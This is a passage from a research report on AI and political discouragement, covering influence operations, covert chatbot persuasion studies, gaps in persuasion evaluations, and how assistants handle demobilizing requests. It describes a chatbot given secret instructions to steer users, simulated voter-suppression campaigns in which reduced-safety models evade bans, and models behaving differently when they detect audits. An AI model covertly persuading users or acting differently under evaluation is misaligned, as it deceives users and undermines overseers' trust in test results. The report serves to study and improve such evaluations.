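Discouragement would probably cost more. If conversations kept one person in 200 from voting, an effect small enough to be consistent with the experiment by Lin and colleagues, each lost vote would cost $736 at $3.68 per conversation, even if everyone who talked supported the opponent. People who agree to discuss politics are also likely to be keener on voting than average.

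Reaching enough people would be hard at any price. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering payment, 73 (0.9%) had a conversation in which they said at least two things. The response rate in Wisconsin was about the same. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the ad to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 votes.

### Fake accounts and websites

Posting on social media is free, but a new account has no audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin, translated material and wrote batches of short comments. Social media accounts that appeared to be in different parts of the world then posted the comments. Across the operations in the report, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference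 mainly to how popular the posting accounts were. The AI swarms described earlier would also have to build or take over an audience.

Fake institutions have the same problem. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) explains that the operators built something that looked credible, filled it with content, and used social media to send people there. They were promoting pro-Russian views, not urging anyone to stay out of politics. Two groups of accounts that probably originated in China targeted debates about AI in the US, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

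Another Chinese effort clearly aimed to discourage people. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" meant to silence critics at home and abroad. The reports suggested that at least hundreds of staff ran thousands of fake accounts. The staff posted in bulk, filed abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts, forged documents, and impersonated US officials to intimidate people.

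These operations mostly don't need to reach many people. A forged letter can work by frightening a single dissident, and if others would have followed her, her silence may keep them inactive too. AI can help with the forgery and translation. The evidence comes mainly from one user's account, although OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of the tactics. OpenAI's summary doesn't estimate how many critics stopped speaking.

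### Videos of despairing soldiers

In November 2025, as Russian forces tried to capture the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk, dozens of AI-generated videos showed supposed Ukrainian soldiers surrendering or weeping. They received millions of views on TikTok, Instagram, Telegram, Facebook and X, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025). Some bore the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Such scenes once required actors, uniforms and vehicles.

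DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced one video in which a tearful conscript says he is 23 and doesn't want to die. Ukraine does not conscript men under 25, and the face belonged to a Russian video streamer. DW found versions in a dozen languages. The clip seems to have come from a TikTok account with dozens of similar ones. Most had only a few thousand views, but the most popular had more than 2.1 million. As with the AI-written posts, making many versions gave the maker more chances of a hit, though it did not give each one a large audience.

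Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, said the videos were meant to demoralize Ukrainians and to convince foreigners that military aid "makes no sense", according to UNITED24 Media's *Deepfake Blitz*. The claim that aid is futile was aimed at people who might otherwise support sending weapons. Most of the videos had captions in foreign languages, which suggests that audiences abroad were the main target.

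But the Center speaks for one side in the war, and the purpose is hard to prove when nobody has identified the makers. Scroll.media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes* describes an NBC News investigation that attributed 21 such videos to unknown actors. Some people may make similar clips simply to attract followers, though these could still demoralize viewers. *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) describes fake American soldiers in miserable conditions, one of whom asks viewers whether she has earned their follow.

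No one appears to have measured whether the Ukrainian videos affected enlistment, desertion or support for aid. View counts don't measure these effects, since they include people who laughed at the videos because of the ill-fitting helmet.

### The chatbots people already use

Users come to a general-purpose chatbot, so it doesn't have to find an audience. Some voters now ask canvassers whether what ChatGPT told them about a candidate is true, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), and campaigns pay to monitor its answers. Outsiders may be able to influence those answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study which found that chatbots reproduce a party's message more coherently when it is consistent across the party's own material, official records and the news. Someone could likewise post on many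 websites that voting is pointless and hope that chatbots repeat the claim.

The company that runs a chatbot can influence users more directly by changing the chatbot's instructions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how effective this could be. They built a chatbot platform, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

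In the stealth group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

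The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm opinions about it and because it relates to everyday questions about work and money. Even so, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the topic after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which brought the share to 60%. The other 40% never encountered it, although the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Overall, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

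Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval that just touched zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, the eight weeks shifted answers by an estimated 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the conversation shifted them by an estimated 21 points.

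The missing 40% explain only part of this gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received the argument because of the secret instructions was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The remarks were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured attitudes weeks after some of the remarks, but immediately after the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

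Compared with the control group, the stealth group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the study, but they were being paid.

### Would discouragement fit more conversations?

A chatbot instructed to talk people out of voting would also have few chances to do so if it had to wait for them to mention elections. Velez and colleagues found that about 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the midterms. They also cite Anthropic's figure of 0.51% for US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026. People in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each, so at 0.7% the average person would have had one about the midterms roughly every 16 weeks.

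An AI could remark in passing that something isn't worth the trouble even when the conversation isn't about politics. The user might be writing to the council, filling in a form, joining a tenants' group or planning a free Saturday. If such a remark fitted one conversation in five, which is an invented figure, a person who had 65 conversations over eight weeks would hear it 13 times, compared with about two mentions of basic income. Nobody has tested whether these remarks would discourage people from acting.

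There are reasons to doubt it. Increasing the number of persuasive conversations did not increase persuasion in this experiment, and someone who hears that a form isn't worth the trouble may not think the same about voting. People would also notice thirteen discouraging remarks more easily than two mentions of a policy, and they may stop using an assistant that keeps telling them not to bother.

Timing could matter more than frequency. A person who asks where her polling place is, or how to word a petition, is close to acting, and a small doubt might make her put it off. The doubt wouldn't have to change her opinion, and she may not recognize the remark as political. In the basic income experiment, the estimated effect was larger, at 0.099 standard deviations, among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey. Velez and colleagues warn against treating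 that comparison as causal, and they measured support for a policy, not whether people acted.

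## What AI persuasion evaluations measure and what they miss

AI companies test how well their models can influence people, often before release, and publish the results in documents called system cards or model cards. A persuasion evaluation may measure how often a model tries to influence people in harmful ways (willingness) or how much people change when it does (effect). A model could pass both kinds of test and still talk people out of acting, because most tests measure changed opinions or dishonest tactics.

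### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes one of the most thorough tests so far. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts.

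In the policy experiments, participants rated a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition, from 0 to 100. About a third then read six cards that all argued for the same side. The others chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges while it covertly argued for a side the researchers had chosen. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics on half of these people, and for the rest gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Participants then rated the proposal again, and the researchers invited them to sign a petition and donate some of their bonus to a fictitious campaign group.

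For the model to succeed in changing a belief, a participant who began on the other side had to move her rating across 50. If she began on the model's side or at exactly 50, her rating had to move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Any other result counted as no success, including no change or a move away from the model's position.

The researchers scored both beliefs and actions as odds. Of the 1,218 people who read the cards, 409 signed the petition and 809 did not, so the odds of signing were 0.51. Of the 1,193 who talked with the manipulative version of the AI, 481 signed and 712 did not, so the odds were 0.68. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 1.34, where 1 would mean that the AI did no better than the cards. The share who signed was 33.6% with the cards, 40.3% with the manipulative version, and 38.8%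 with the version that had no manipulative instructions.

Gemini was most effective in finance. Among people who began neutral or leaning towards the investment it promoted, 49% moved much further towards it after talking with the manipulative version, compared with 17% after reading cards. Participants were also more willing to stake a bonus on their chosen investments. In the policy experiments, donations rose from about 12% to 15%, a difference that could have been due to chance. In health, the manipulative version changed some people's preferences between two supplements, but neither version detectably changed what people did.

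Another AI model checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version given manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the other version, but the two versions changed beliefs and actions about equally. Attacking other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more successful persuasion, and appeals to fear or guilt with less. The persuading model may have used fear when a participant was already resisting, so the association doesn't show that fear backfires. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulation doesn't consistently predict its success, and that evaluators should measure both.

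### Why a lost signature looks like a weak model

The researchers always offered participants a petition that matched their final view. Suppose a woman rates a proposal at 75 and would sign a petition for it. The model argues against the proposal, and her rating falls to 60. She is still in favour but no longer sure it is worth the trouble, so she doesn't sign the petition supporting it. The model has prevented a signature, but by the study's measures it has failed, because her rating stayed above 50 and she signed nothing.

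Akbulut and colleagues describe the petition score in two ways, and her lost signature would be hard to notice under either. If the score counts every signature on whichever petition people received, many such losses would push the odds ratio below 1, which would look like weak persuasion. If it counts only signatures for the side the model argued for, hers wouldn't count even if she signed, so losing it wouldn't change the score.

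Under the second way of counting, the petition would also partly measure belief. If everyone who began on the model's side stayed there, about 77% of those who talked with the manipulative version ended on that side, compared with 69% of those who read the cards. Even if people on that side were equally likely to sign in both groups, this difference would raise signing from 33.6% to 37.7%, which is more than half of the observed increase.

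One health result shows how researchers may interpret a score below 1. Among people who began neutral or on the model's side, 50% strengthened their preference after talking with the version that had no manipulative instructions, compared with 58% after reading cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics made the conversations less engaging, and that the cards, presented as reviews by focus groups, were unusually persuasive. These explanations are sensible for a preference between supplements, but researchers who applied the same reasoning to a petition could dismiss evidence that a model had made people less willing to sign.

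The researchers also never told Gemini to stop anyone from acting, so their study can't show whether it could. Because the cards argued for a side too, the study would miss any discouragement that the cards and the chatbot caused equally.

The eight cues are false promises, false urgency, appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on other groups, pressure to conform, doubt about the user's own perception, and doubt about the people and institutions around her. None is an appeal to hopelessness or futility. Some tend to push people towards action, since urgency hurries them and the definition of guilt includes making someone feel bad for doing nothing. The judge might still flag some discouraging replies. Exaggerating the danger of a march is an appeal to fear, and telling a user that she couldn't organize one might count as doubt about her perception, since that cue also covers doubt about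 her capabilities. But a calm remark that councils ignore petitions may contain none of the eight.

Adding futility as a ninth cue would be difficult because a claim that acting is futile may be true. The AI judge was also much less reliable on ambiguous replies. It matched the experts' labels on about 95% of clear examples, but matched human raters on only 57% of harder ones.

### What other evaluations record

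Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated social media environment in which the model opens accounts, posts, and works around bans over a campaign of several weeks. In one scenario, which the card calls voter suppression, the model's task is to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored a median of 29.5 out of 32, compared with 24 for Mythos 5 and 18.5 for Sonnet 5. The fully trained models refused the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that a version of that model with reduced safety training was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 on the influence-campaign test.

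This score measures how well a model runs a campaign, not whether the campaign discourages anyone from acting. Claude plays the users the campaign targets. Anthropic called the Mythos 5.1 result inconclusive, partly because the users were simulated and partly because the score was close to the maximum. The company's description of its higher risk threshold mentions building relationships, exploiting trust and manipulating beliefs over the long term, but not discouraging people from acting.

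Using simulated people can also change how the model behaves. In the DeepMind study, the manipulative version of Gemini used at least one cue in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, more than twice the rate with real ones. The researchers think this was probably because real and simulated participants interact differently.

Anthropic's election tests measure which election requests a model will help with. Mythos 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.67% of 300 harmful requests and refused none of 300 legitimate ones. In longer conversations designed to wear down its refusals, 90% of its responses were appropriate. When a user asked for a novel scene about a deceptive phone call, it wrote the scene but left out the script of the call. The tests are based on Anthropic's usage policy. As Anthropic summarizes them, the policy's election rules forbid deceptive campaigns and misleading information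 about voting processes, neither of which includes an honest opinion that voting is pointless.

The Siasat Daily's *Latest AI model poses ‘medium risk’ for political persuasion via text* reports that in 2024 OpenAI measured how articles and chatbots from GPT-4o affected participants' opinions on political topics. Text just crossed into the "medium risk" category, while voice stayed in the low one. An August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 describes a different test, in which OpenAI scores the model's replies in deliberately difficult conversations about disallowed content. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the GPT-5.5 system card that the results came from offline evaluations except where noted. Such tests can show that a model writes something it shouldn't, but they don't measure how readers respond.

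Larger experiments with people have mostly measured attitudes. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran three experiments in which people talked with one of 19 models. According to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the team compared eight persuasion strategies and found that asking the model to provide information worked best, moving attitudes 2.26 points more than simply asking it to persuade.

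That benchmark tested seven models on 19,145 people. Some participants watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page, a more neutral comparison than the DeepMind cards. The chatbots argued both for and against policies, but in the second of the two experiments they always argued against the participant's existing view. The researchers asked about agreement with the policy immediately afterwards, and their main measure counted any level of support as a yes. A supporter who went from strong to lukewarm agreement would not have changed the result, although she might have lost the motivation to act.

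Benchmarks that measure whether a model is willing to persuade often use no human participants. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) has one AI model talk to another about benign, conspiratorial and harmful topics, and records whether the first tries to persuade the second. It could therefore count an attempt to talk someone out of voting even if the attempt failed. It does not score how strong an attempt is, because the AI evaluator had trouble distinguishing weak attempts from strong ones.

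Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an examination of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal workings suggested that in 43% of audit transcripts it treated the situation as a test and let this influence an important choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse. A high refusal rate on election prompts may therefore overstate how often the model would refuse to help a real campaign.

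The table also includes the petition and US voting experiments described earlier, which were research studies and not company safety tests.

| Evaluation | Outcome | Direction tested | Would a fall in action register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Beliefs, petition signing, donations and other choices | Towards one side or option | At best as a low score |
| Anthropic, influence campaigns | Quality of a simulated campaign | Lowering turnout, inflaming divisions | No, the targets are simulated |
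| Anthropic, election prompts | Refusals and appropriate replies | Harmful and legitimate requests | No, it scores only replies |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o in 2024 | Opinions | Towards a political position | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Replies about disallowed content | Resisting difficult requests | No, it scores only replies |
| UK AI Security Institute | Attitudes | Towards a political position | No |
| *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* | Agreement with a policy | For and against | No |
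| *It's the Thought that Counts* | Attempts to persuade | Towards benign or harmful positions | No, both speakers are AI models |
| Petition experiments | Attitudes and real signatures | Towards signing | Yes, but no version discouraged signing |
| US voting experiment | Candidate preference and stated chance of voting | Both encouraging and discouraging | Only as a change in stated intention |

### A test that could detect discouragement

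A better test would start with people who are already inclined to act. If a third of participants would sign a petition and the model talks one in ten of them out of it, signing falls by about 3 percentage points. If 90% would sign, the same success rate lowers signing by 9 points, to 81%. Researchers would need about 3,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the first drop, but about 240 for the second. They could recruit people who had signed similar petitions before, or who had said weeks earlier that they wanted to. Asking just before the conversation instead might make people stick to their answer.

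Each participant would then have one of four conversations, chosen at random. The control group would discuss a neutral topic such as cooking. A second group would discuss the cause with a model that had no instructions to persuade, which would show whether the model discourages people by default. The model would try to discourage action in the third group and encourage it in the fourth. If encouragement had no effect, the action would probably be a poor test of discouragement too.

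Afterwards, everyone would be offered a real petition on each side and could sign either or neither. The woman whose support fell from 75 to 60 would then be recorded as signing neither, and the researchers could compare the number of such people in each group. Other low-stakes actions could also be used, such as emailing a councillor or booking a place at a public meeting. Half of the participants should get the offer immediately and the other half after a week, since discouragement may wear off overnight or may matter only once the excitement of the conversation has gone. Making both offers to the same people would be less informative, because their first decision could influence their second.

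The rule for passing matters as much as the measurements. If a model passes whenever researchers find no statistically significant fall in action, a company can improve its model's chances of passing by running a small experiment, which is less likely to detect a fall. A model should pass only if the results rule out a fall larger than a limit set in advance. Researchers should also report increases in action, because a model that greatly increases action on one side is also a concern.

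Evaluations should score a model's willingness to discourage people separately from its effect when it complies. If one model refuses nine out of ten such requests but lowers action by 5 points when it complies, and another always complies but lowers action by only 0.5 points, both lower action by an average of 0.5 points per request. The first is much more dangerous if someone finds a way around its refusals, so averaging willingness and effect together would hide the difference that matters most for safeguards. Researchers could measure effect with a version of the model that has reduced safety training, as Anthropic does in its campaign test, and willingness with the version the public uses.

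### How many people the test needs

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who act in the control group, and p₂ is the share who act after discouragement. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall from 60% to 58%, the term in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.2436 = 0.4836 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so each group needs about 9,500 people. A fall from 60% to 59.5% needs about 151,000 per group, because detecting an effect a quarter as large takes about 16 times as many people.

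Each group in the DeepMind policy experiments had about 1,200 people, enough to detect a change in signing of about 5 percentage points. Even the 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* would be barely enough to detect a 2-point fall in a single comparison. Ruling out a 2-point fall, as the stricter passing rule would require, takes about as many people.

A large AI company could afford such a test. Researchers who recruited people through Meta ads paid $3.68 per conversation. At that price, two groups of 9,500 would cost about $70,000, and two groups of 151,000 about $1.1 million. Follow-up and staff would cost extra. If past behaviour explains half of the variation in who acts, using data on it could halve the number of participants needed.

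Recruiting people who are almost certain to act would also reduce the number of participants needed. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800 people per group instead of 9,500. But the most committed people may also be the hardest to discourage, so testing only them could make a model look safer than it is. A test should include some people who are inclined to act but might easily put it off.

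### Experiments that could cost real votes

If the action were voting in a real election, a true effect of 2 points in a discouraged group of 9,500 people would mean 190 fewer votes. Searching for a 0.5-point effect would take 151,000 people and mean 755 fewer votes. Researchers looking for smaller effects would therefore prevent more votes in total, possibly enough to change the winner of a close local race. Participants can consent to a study that may lower their own chance of voting, but they can't consent on behalf of neighbours who would be affected by a different result.

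Telling participants the truth before the polls close, as in the US voting experiment, would protect most of the votes, but researchers couldn't measure how many the conversation would have prevented. Splitting the sample evenly between parties would make the experiment less likely to change who wins, but people would still lose their chance to vote. Withholding lawful ads that would have run anyway adds no harm, but researchers can't use this method to test an unreleased model. Petitions and similar actions are better for routine testing because researchers can offer people a second chance to act.

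The DeepMind study avoided real political consequences by inventing its campaign groups. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the work, and participants finished with a video, written explanations and a compulsory quiz to check their understanding. But the researchers had to deceive participants about the groups and stop them from leaving the browser window to look the groups up. Using a real petition would require less deception, but the organizers would lose any signatures the experiment discouraged. Researchers who use one should tell the organizers about the experiment beforehand and report how many signatures were still lost after participants were offered a second chance to sign.

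A delayed follow-up makes the problem harder, because participants must stay uninformed until researchers have measured whether the discouragement lasts. A week's delay seems defensible for a petition that will stay open for months, but not for a vote in three days. Researchers should also exclude people who are likely to take a message about hopelessness personally, such as those with depression, and let everyone leave early. They would learn less about the users who may be most vulnerable, but they would avoid experimenting on them.

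Akbulut and colleagues used simulated participants partly so that they could give the model more aggressive instructions than would be acceptable with real people. Evaluators of discouragement could likewise use simulated users to test whether a model will produce cruel or frightening messages, and measure the effects of milder messages on real people. They should also be careful about what they publish. *It's the Thought that Counts* warns that its benchmark could help someone train a more persuasive model, and a ranked list of discouraging arguments would help anyone running a suppression campaign. Publishing effect sizes but restricting access to the transcripts would reduce that risk.

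### Can existing tests serve as a proxy?

A company might reply that it doesn't need a separate test for discouragement, because a model that is good at changing minds is probably good at arguing in general. Its persuasion score should therefore give a fair idea of how well it could discourage people. If so, the existing tests would already identify the most dangerous models.

The DeepMind results give this argument some support. Gemini changed beliefs most in finance, less in policy and least in health. Its effects on decisions involving money followed the same order, with odds ratios of 1.52, 1.25 and 1.16 for the manipulative version, but its effects on other actions did not. Gemini clearly increased petition signing but did not detectably make people more likely to consult a financial adviser, even though it changed beliefs much more in finance. In the policy and health experiments, Indian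 participants strengthened their beliefs less often than British and American participants but were more willing to act. These comparisons are loose, because signing a petition and seeing an adviser are different decisions, and people in different countries may respond differently to the same offer.

The petition experiments found no clear link between effects on attitudes and effects on signing, though their estimates were imprecise. The US voting experiment suggests that a persuasion score could also exaggerate the danger of discouragement, since its chatbots changed preferences without detectably lowering people's stated chance of voting. Persuasion and discouragement may still be linked, but a company can't assume that a low score on one implies a low score on the other.

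Anthropic's campaign test is a more direct proxy because the model's task is to lower turnout. A high score is a warning sign that the model can run such a campaign, and a low score would be some reassurance that it couldn't do so alone. But even a skillfully run campaign may not discourage anyone, and the test doesn't cover discouragement outside a campaign, which might come from a single well-timed remark.

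Researchers could check the proxy by running the better test on several models and comparing the results with their existing scores. With seven models, the number in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Testing each model for a 2-point fall against a shared control group would take about 76,000 people. A cheaper first study would use people who are very likely to act and a model with reduced safety training that openly tries to stop them. Researchers would have less reason to pay for the larger study if this one produced no fall. If it produced a large fall, companies could no longer rely on persuasion scores alone.

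## How AI assistants should handle requests for discouraging content

AI companies have to decide which requests for discouraging content their models should accept, even if they know exactly how well those models can discourage people. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on this, and they seem to disagree about messages that are discouraging but true.

### What the written rules cover

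OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "demobilization activities" in the same line as political campaigning, lobbying and election interference, but OpenAI does not define the term. The ban probably covers honest messages as well as dishonest ones, because political campaigning is often honest and the same line bans it. However, the line comes under a general ban on manipulating people, deceiving them or interfering with their rights, which might suggest that only dishonest discouragement counts. The policy was clearer in early 2024, when it barred applications that discourage voting and gave "claiming a vote is meaningless" as an example, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI knows its tech might get misused in major elections*. That example tells people that acting is futile, and the rule made no exception for such messages when they are accurate.

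Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans content designed to suppress turnout or "discourage legitimate political participation through deception or intimidation". On the most natural reading, a calm and accurate argument that voting is futile does not break this rule. Other clauses cover some accurate but underhand campaigns by forbidding users from hiding who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion, running fake personas, or building products that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour.

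Google and Meta have focused on false or misleading content. Google's prohibited use policy (December 2024) bans "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" that are meant to deceive. The terms for Meta's downloadable Llama 4 models (2025) ban creating or promoting disinformation, though Meta's own assistant now runs on a different model, Muse Spark. Neither ban would cover an accurate message that discourages people.

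The evidence about xAI's chatbot, Grok, is indirect. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told Hendrix (2026) in the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that xAI's published instructions for Grok listed disallowed activities, such as helping to build a nuclear bomb, but did not mention election disinformation. These instructions to the model may be narrower than xAI's terms for its customers.

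OpenAI treats images more cautiously than text. Since October 2026 it has answered requests for pictures that "may discourage voting" with cartoons, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). This applies whether or not the scene is plausible, which makes sense because a realistic photograph of a queue that never existed is false evidence, even though long queues are common.

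### What testers have asked for

The Brennan Center tested six chatbots between February and August 2026. All six refused to endorse false claims about election fraud, even under pressure, Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. When the testers asked for 100 prompts that would make image generators produce fake evidence of fraud, most chatbots refused, but Grok wrote them. Every image, video and audio tool the team tried produced some convincing fakes. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) retested six image generators in October and report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one company showed real improvement. That company was evidently OpenAI, since Ahmed describes ChatGPT switching to cartoons.

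One of the fake images showed a raid on a voter registration drive. It could frighten people out of registering, but the Brennan Center included it as an example of false content. The Brennan Center did not ask the chatbots for true messages that would keep people at home.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, came slightly closer. The researchers put false or misleading claims about elections to six models, 300 times in English and 300 in Spanish. The models affirmed the claim in four English responses and seven Spanish ones. The researchers also checked whether the models advised users to change how they vote, and found no suggestions that could disrupt an election. But they were testing how models respond to a user's false belief, and a user whose discouraging belief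 is true presents a different problem.

Other tests in 2026 also concerned falsehood or favouritism. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots with web access avoided state-spread falsehoods better than search engines did. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) summarizes a study in which the campaign group Ekō found that four chatbots did both.

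Earlier Claude models also did well on Anthropic's 600 election requests, half of them harmful. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Anthropic has tested requests for voter suppression tactics since 2023, as it explained before the 2024 elections, but the update gives no separate score for them. A model can score well overall and still be weak in a small category. If ten of the 300 harmful requests concerned discouragement, a model could pass all ten and still fail about a quarter of such requests in general.

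No published test appears to have asked AI assistants for true, openly signed content meant to discourage people from acting, or compared their responses with those to matching requests to mobilize people. The closest test is a simulated campaign to depress voter turnout in Anthropic's system cards, which the fully trained models refused to run. That task also involved using multiple accounts and evading bans, so the refusals don't show how the models would respond to a request for an honest message.

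### Eight requests

Suppose a user wants a flyer telling people to vote on Wednesday when the election is on Tuesday. Every company's rules on deception should lead its assistant to refuse, and the assistant should also give the correct date and a link to the election office. The user may be mistaken about the date. In tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, Muse Spark twice gave 4 November as the date of the 2026 midterms, which took place on the 3rd. Correcting the date without accusing the user helps anyone who made an honest mistake, and it doesn't help someone who wants to mislead voters.

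Suppose a consultant for candidate B asks for ads to discourage candidate A's wavering supporters from voting. The ads will state only true facts, but they will appear to come from a disappointed local resident. The assistant should refuse, because readers will judge the facts differently if they think a neighbour chose them. Anthropic's rules forbid the hidden sponsorship, and OpenAI's forbid discouraging people from voting and large-scale campaign messaging.

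If the consultant agrees to put candidate B's name on the ads, Anthropic's election clauses would probably allow them, but OpenAI's rules still would not. An assistant that isn't barred from campaign work could reasonably help write true criticism of candidate A, even though some readers may respond by not voting. It should decline to identify which readers are closest to giving up on voting, or to keep rewriting the ads to lower turnout as much as possible, because those tasks make sense only if the aim is to stop people from voting.

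The third request comes from an opposition leader who wants to call for a boycott of an election she considers rigged. She will sign the appeal and deliver it as a speech. The assistant should help her, check her factual claims, and mention that a boycott could give the government every seat. Anthropic's policy allows this. OpenAI's policy is unclear. A boycott appeal is demobilization in the ordinary sense of the word, but OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* permits help with speeches that a person will deliver.

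An essay defending abstention from voting is an easier case, because readers expect to disagree with parts of an essay's argument and usually have time to do so. A philosophy student who asks for one should get as good an essay as a student who asks for a defence of compulsory voting. The assistant may offer to add the main objections but should not insist on them.

If an employer asks for a letter urging staff to vote against a union, the assistant can help him describe dues, explain that bargaining may not produce a raise, and state his opinion under his own name. It should leave out any hint that he will close the site or refuse to bargain, because such hints can be unlawful in the United States. It should also advise him to have a labour lawyer read the letter, since small changes of wording can turn an opinion into a threat.

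A novelist and a researcher may both ask for a sample suppression message. The novelist mostly needs the scene, with the caller's nerves and the listener's doubt, and an assistant can write that without a complete script. Mythos 5.1 set the same limit in the test described earlier. A researcher may need complete messages for participants to read. An assistant can write a few mild ones about an invented petition or a fictional election, and help with the consent form and the debriefing.

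Fictional labels offer limited protection. In the Brennan Center's first tests, one version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only with a watermark labeling it fictional, but a faster version then removed the watermark. When the image generator Runway replaced ballots with ordinary mail in a picture of tampering, Gemini put the ballots back. Anyone can likewise replace an invented town with a real one. The assistant should therefore limit how many messages it writes and how closely it tailors them, rather than rely on the label.

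A user who asks whether voting is worth it should get an honest answer, including that her vote is unlikely to decide the result. She is asking only about her own vote. If the assistant refused, she would have to look for an answer elsewhere, perhaps from someone who wants her to stay at home.

Finally, a youth worker might ask for a campaign to dissuade young men from a revenge attack, or a charity might ask for one to dissuade people from harming themselves. Both count as demobilization, and the assistant should help with both. For the self-harm campaign, it should suggest that clinicians review the drafts, and it should avoid shame and graphic detail. The assistant should be more careful when an official asks for messages telling people to stay away from a march because it might turn violent, since these would discourage the protest itself and not only violence such as throwing stones.

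### What separates the cases

If the opposition leader adds a false claim to her signed boycott appeal, saying that officials have already burned the ballots, her supporters can no longer judge whether a boycott makes sense. If she instead keeps every claim true but signs the appeal as a group of neutral election monitors, her supporters can judge the claims but not her motive for choosing them. Either change is enough reason for an AI assistant to refuse until she reverses it.

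Selecting the audience is less clear-cut. Most political messages have a chosen audience, and the leader is writing to her own supporters. Targeting becomes a problem when the sender picks people because they are vulnerable or because they belong to a side the sender wants to lose, especially if nobody else can see the message and reply to it. Unlike a speech in a public square, an ad that only wavering supporters receive may go unanswered.

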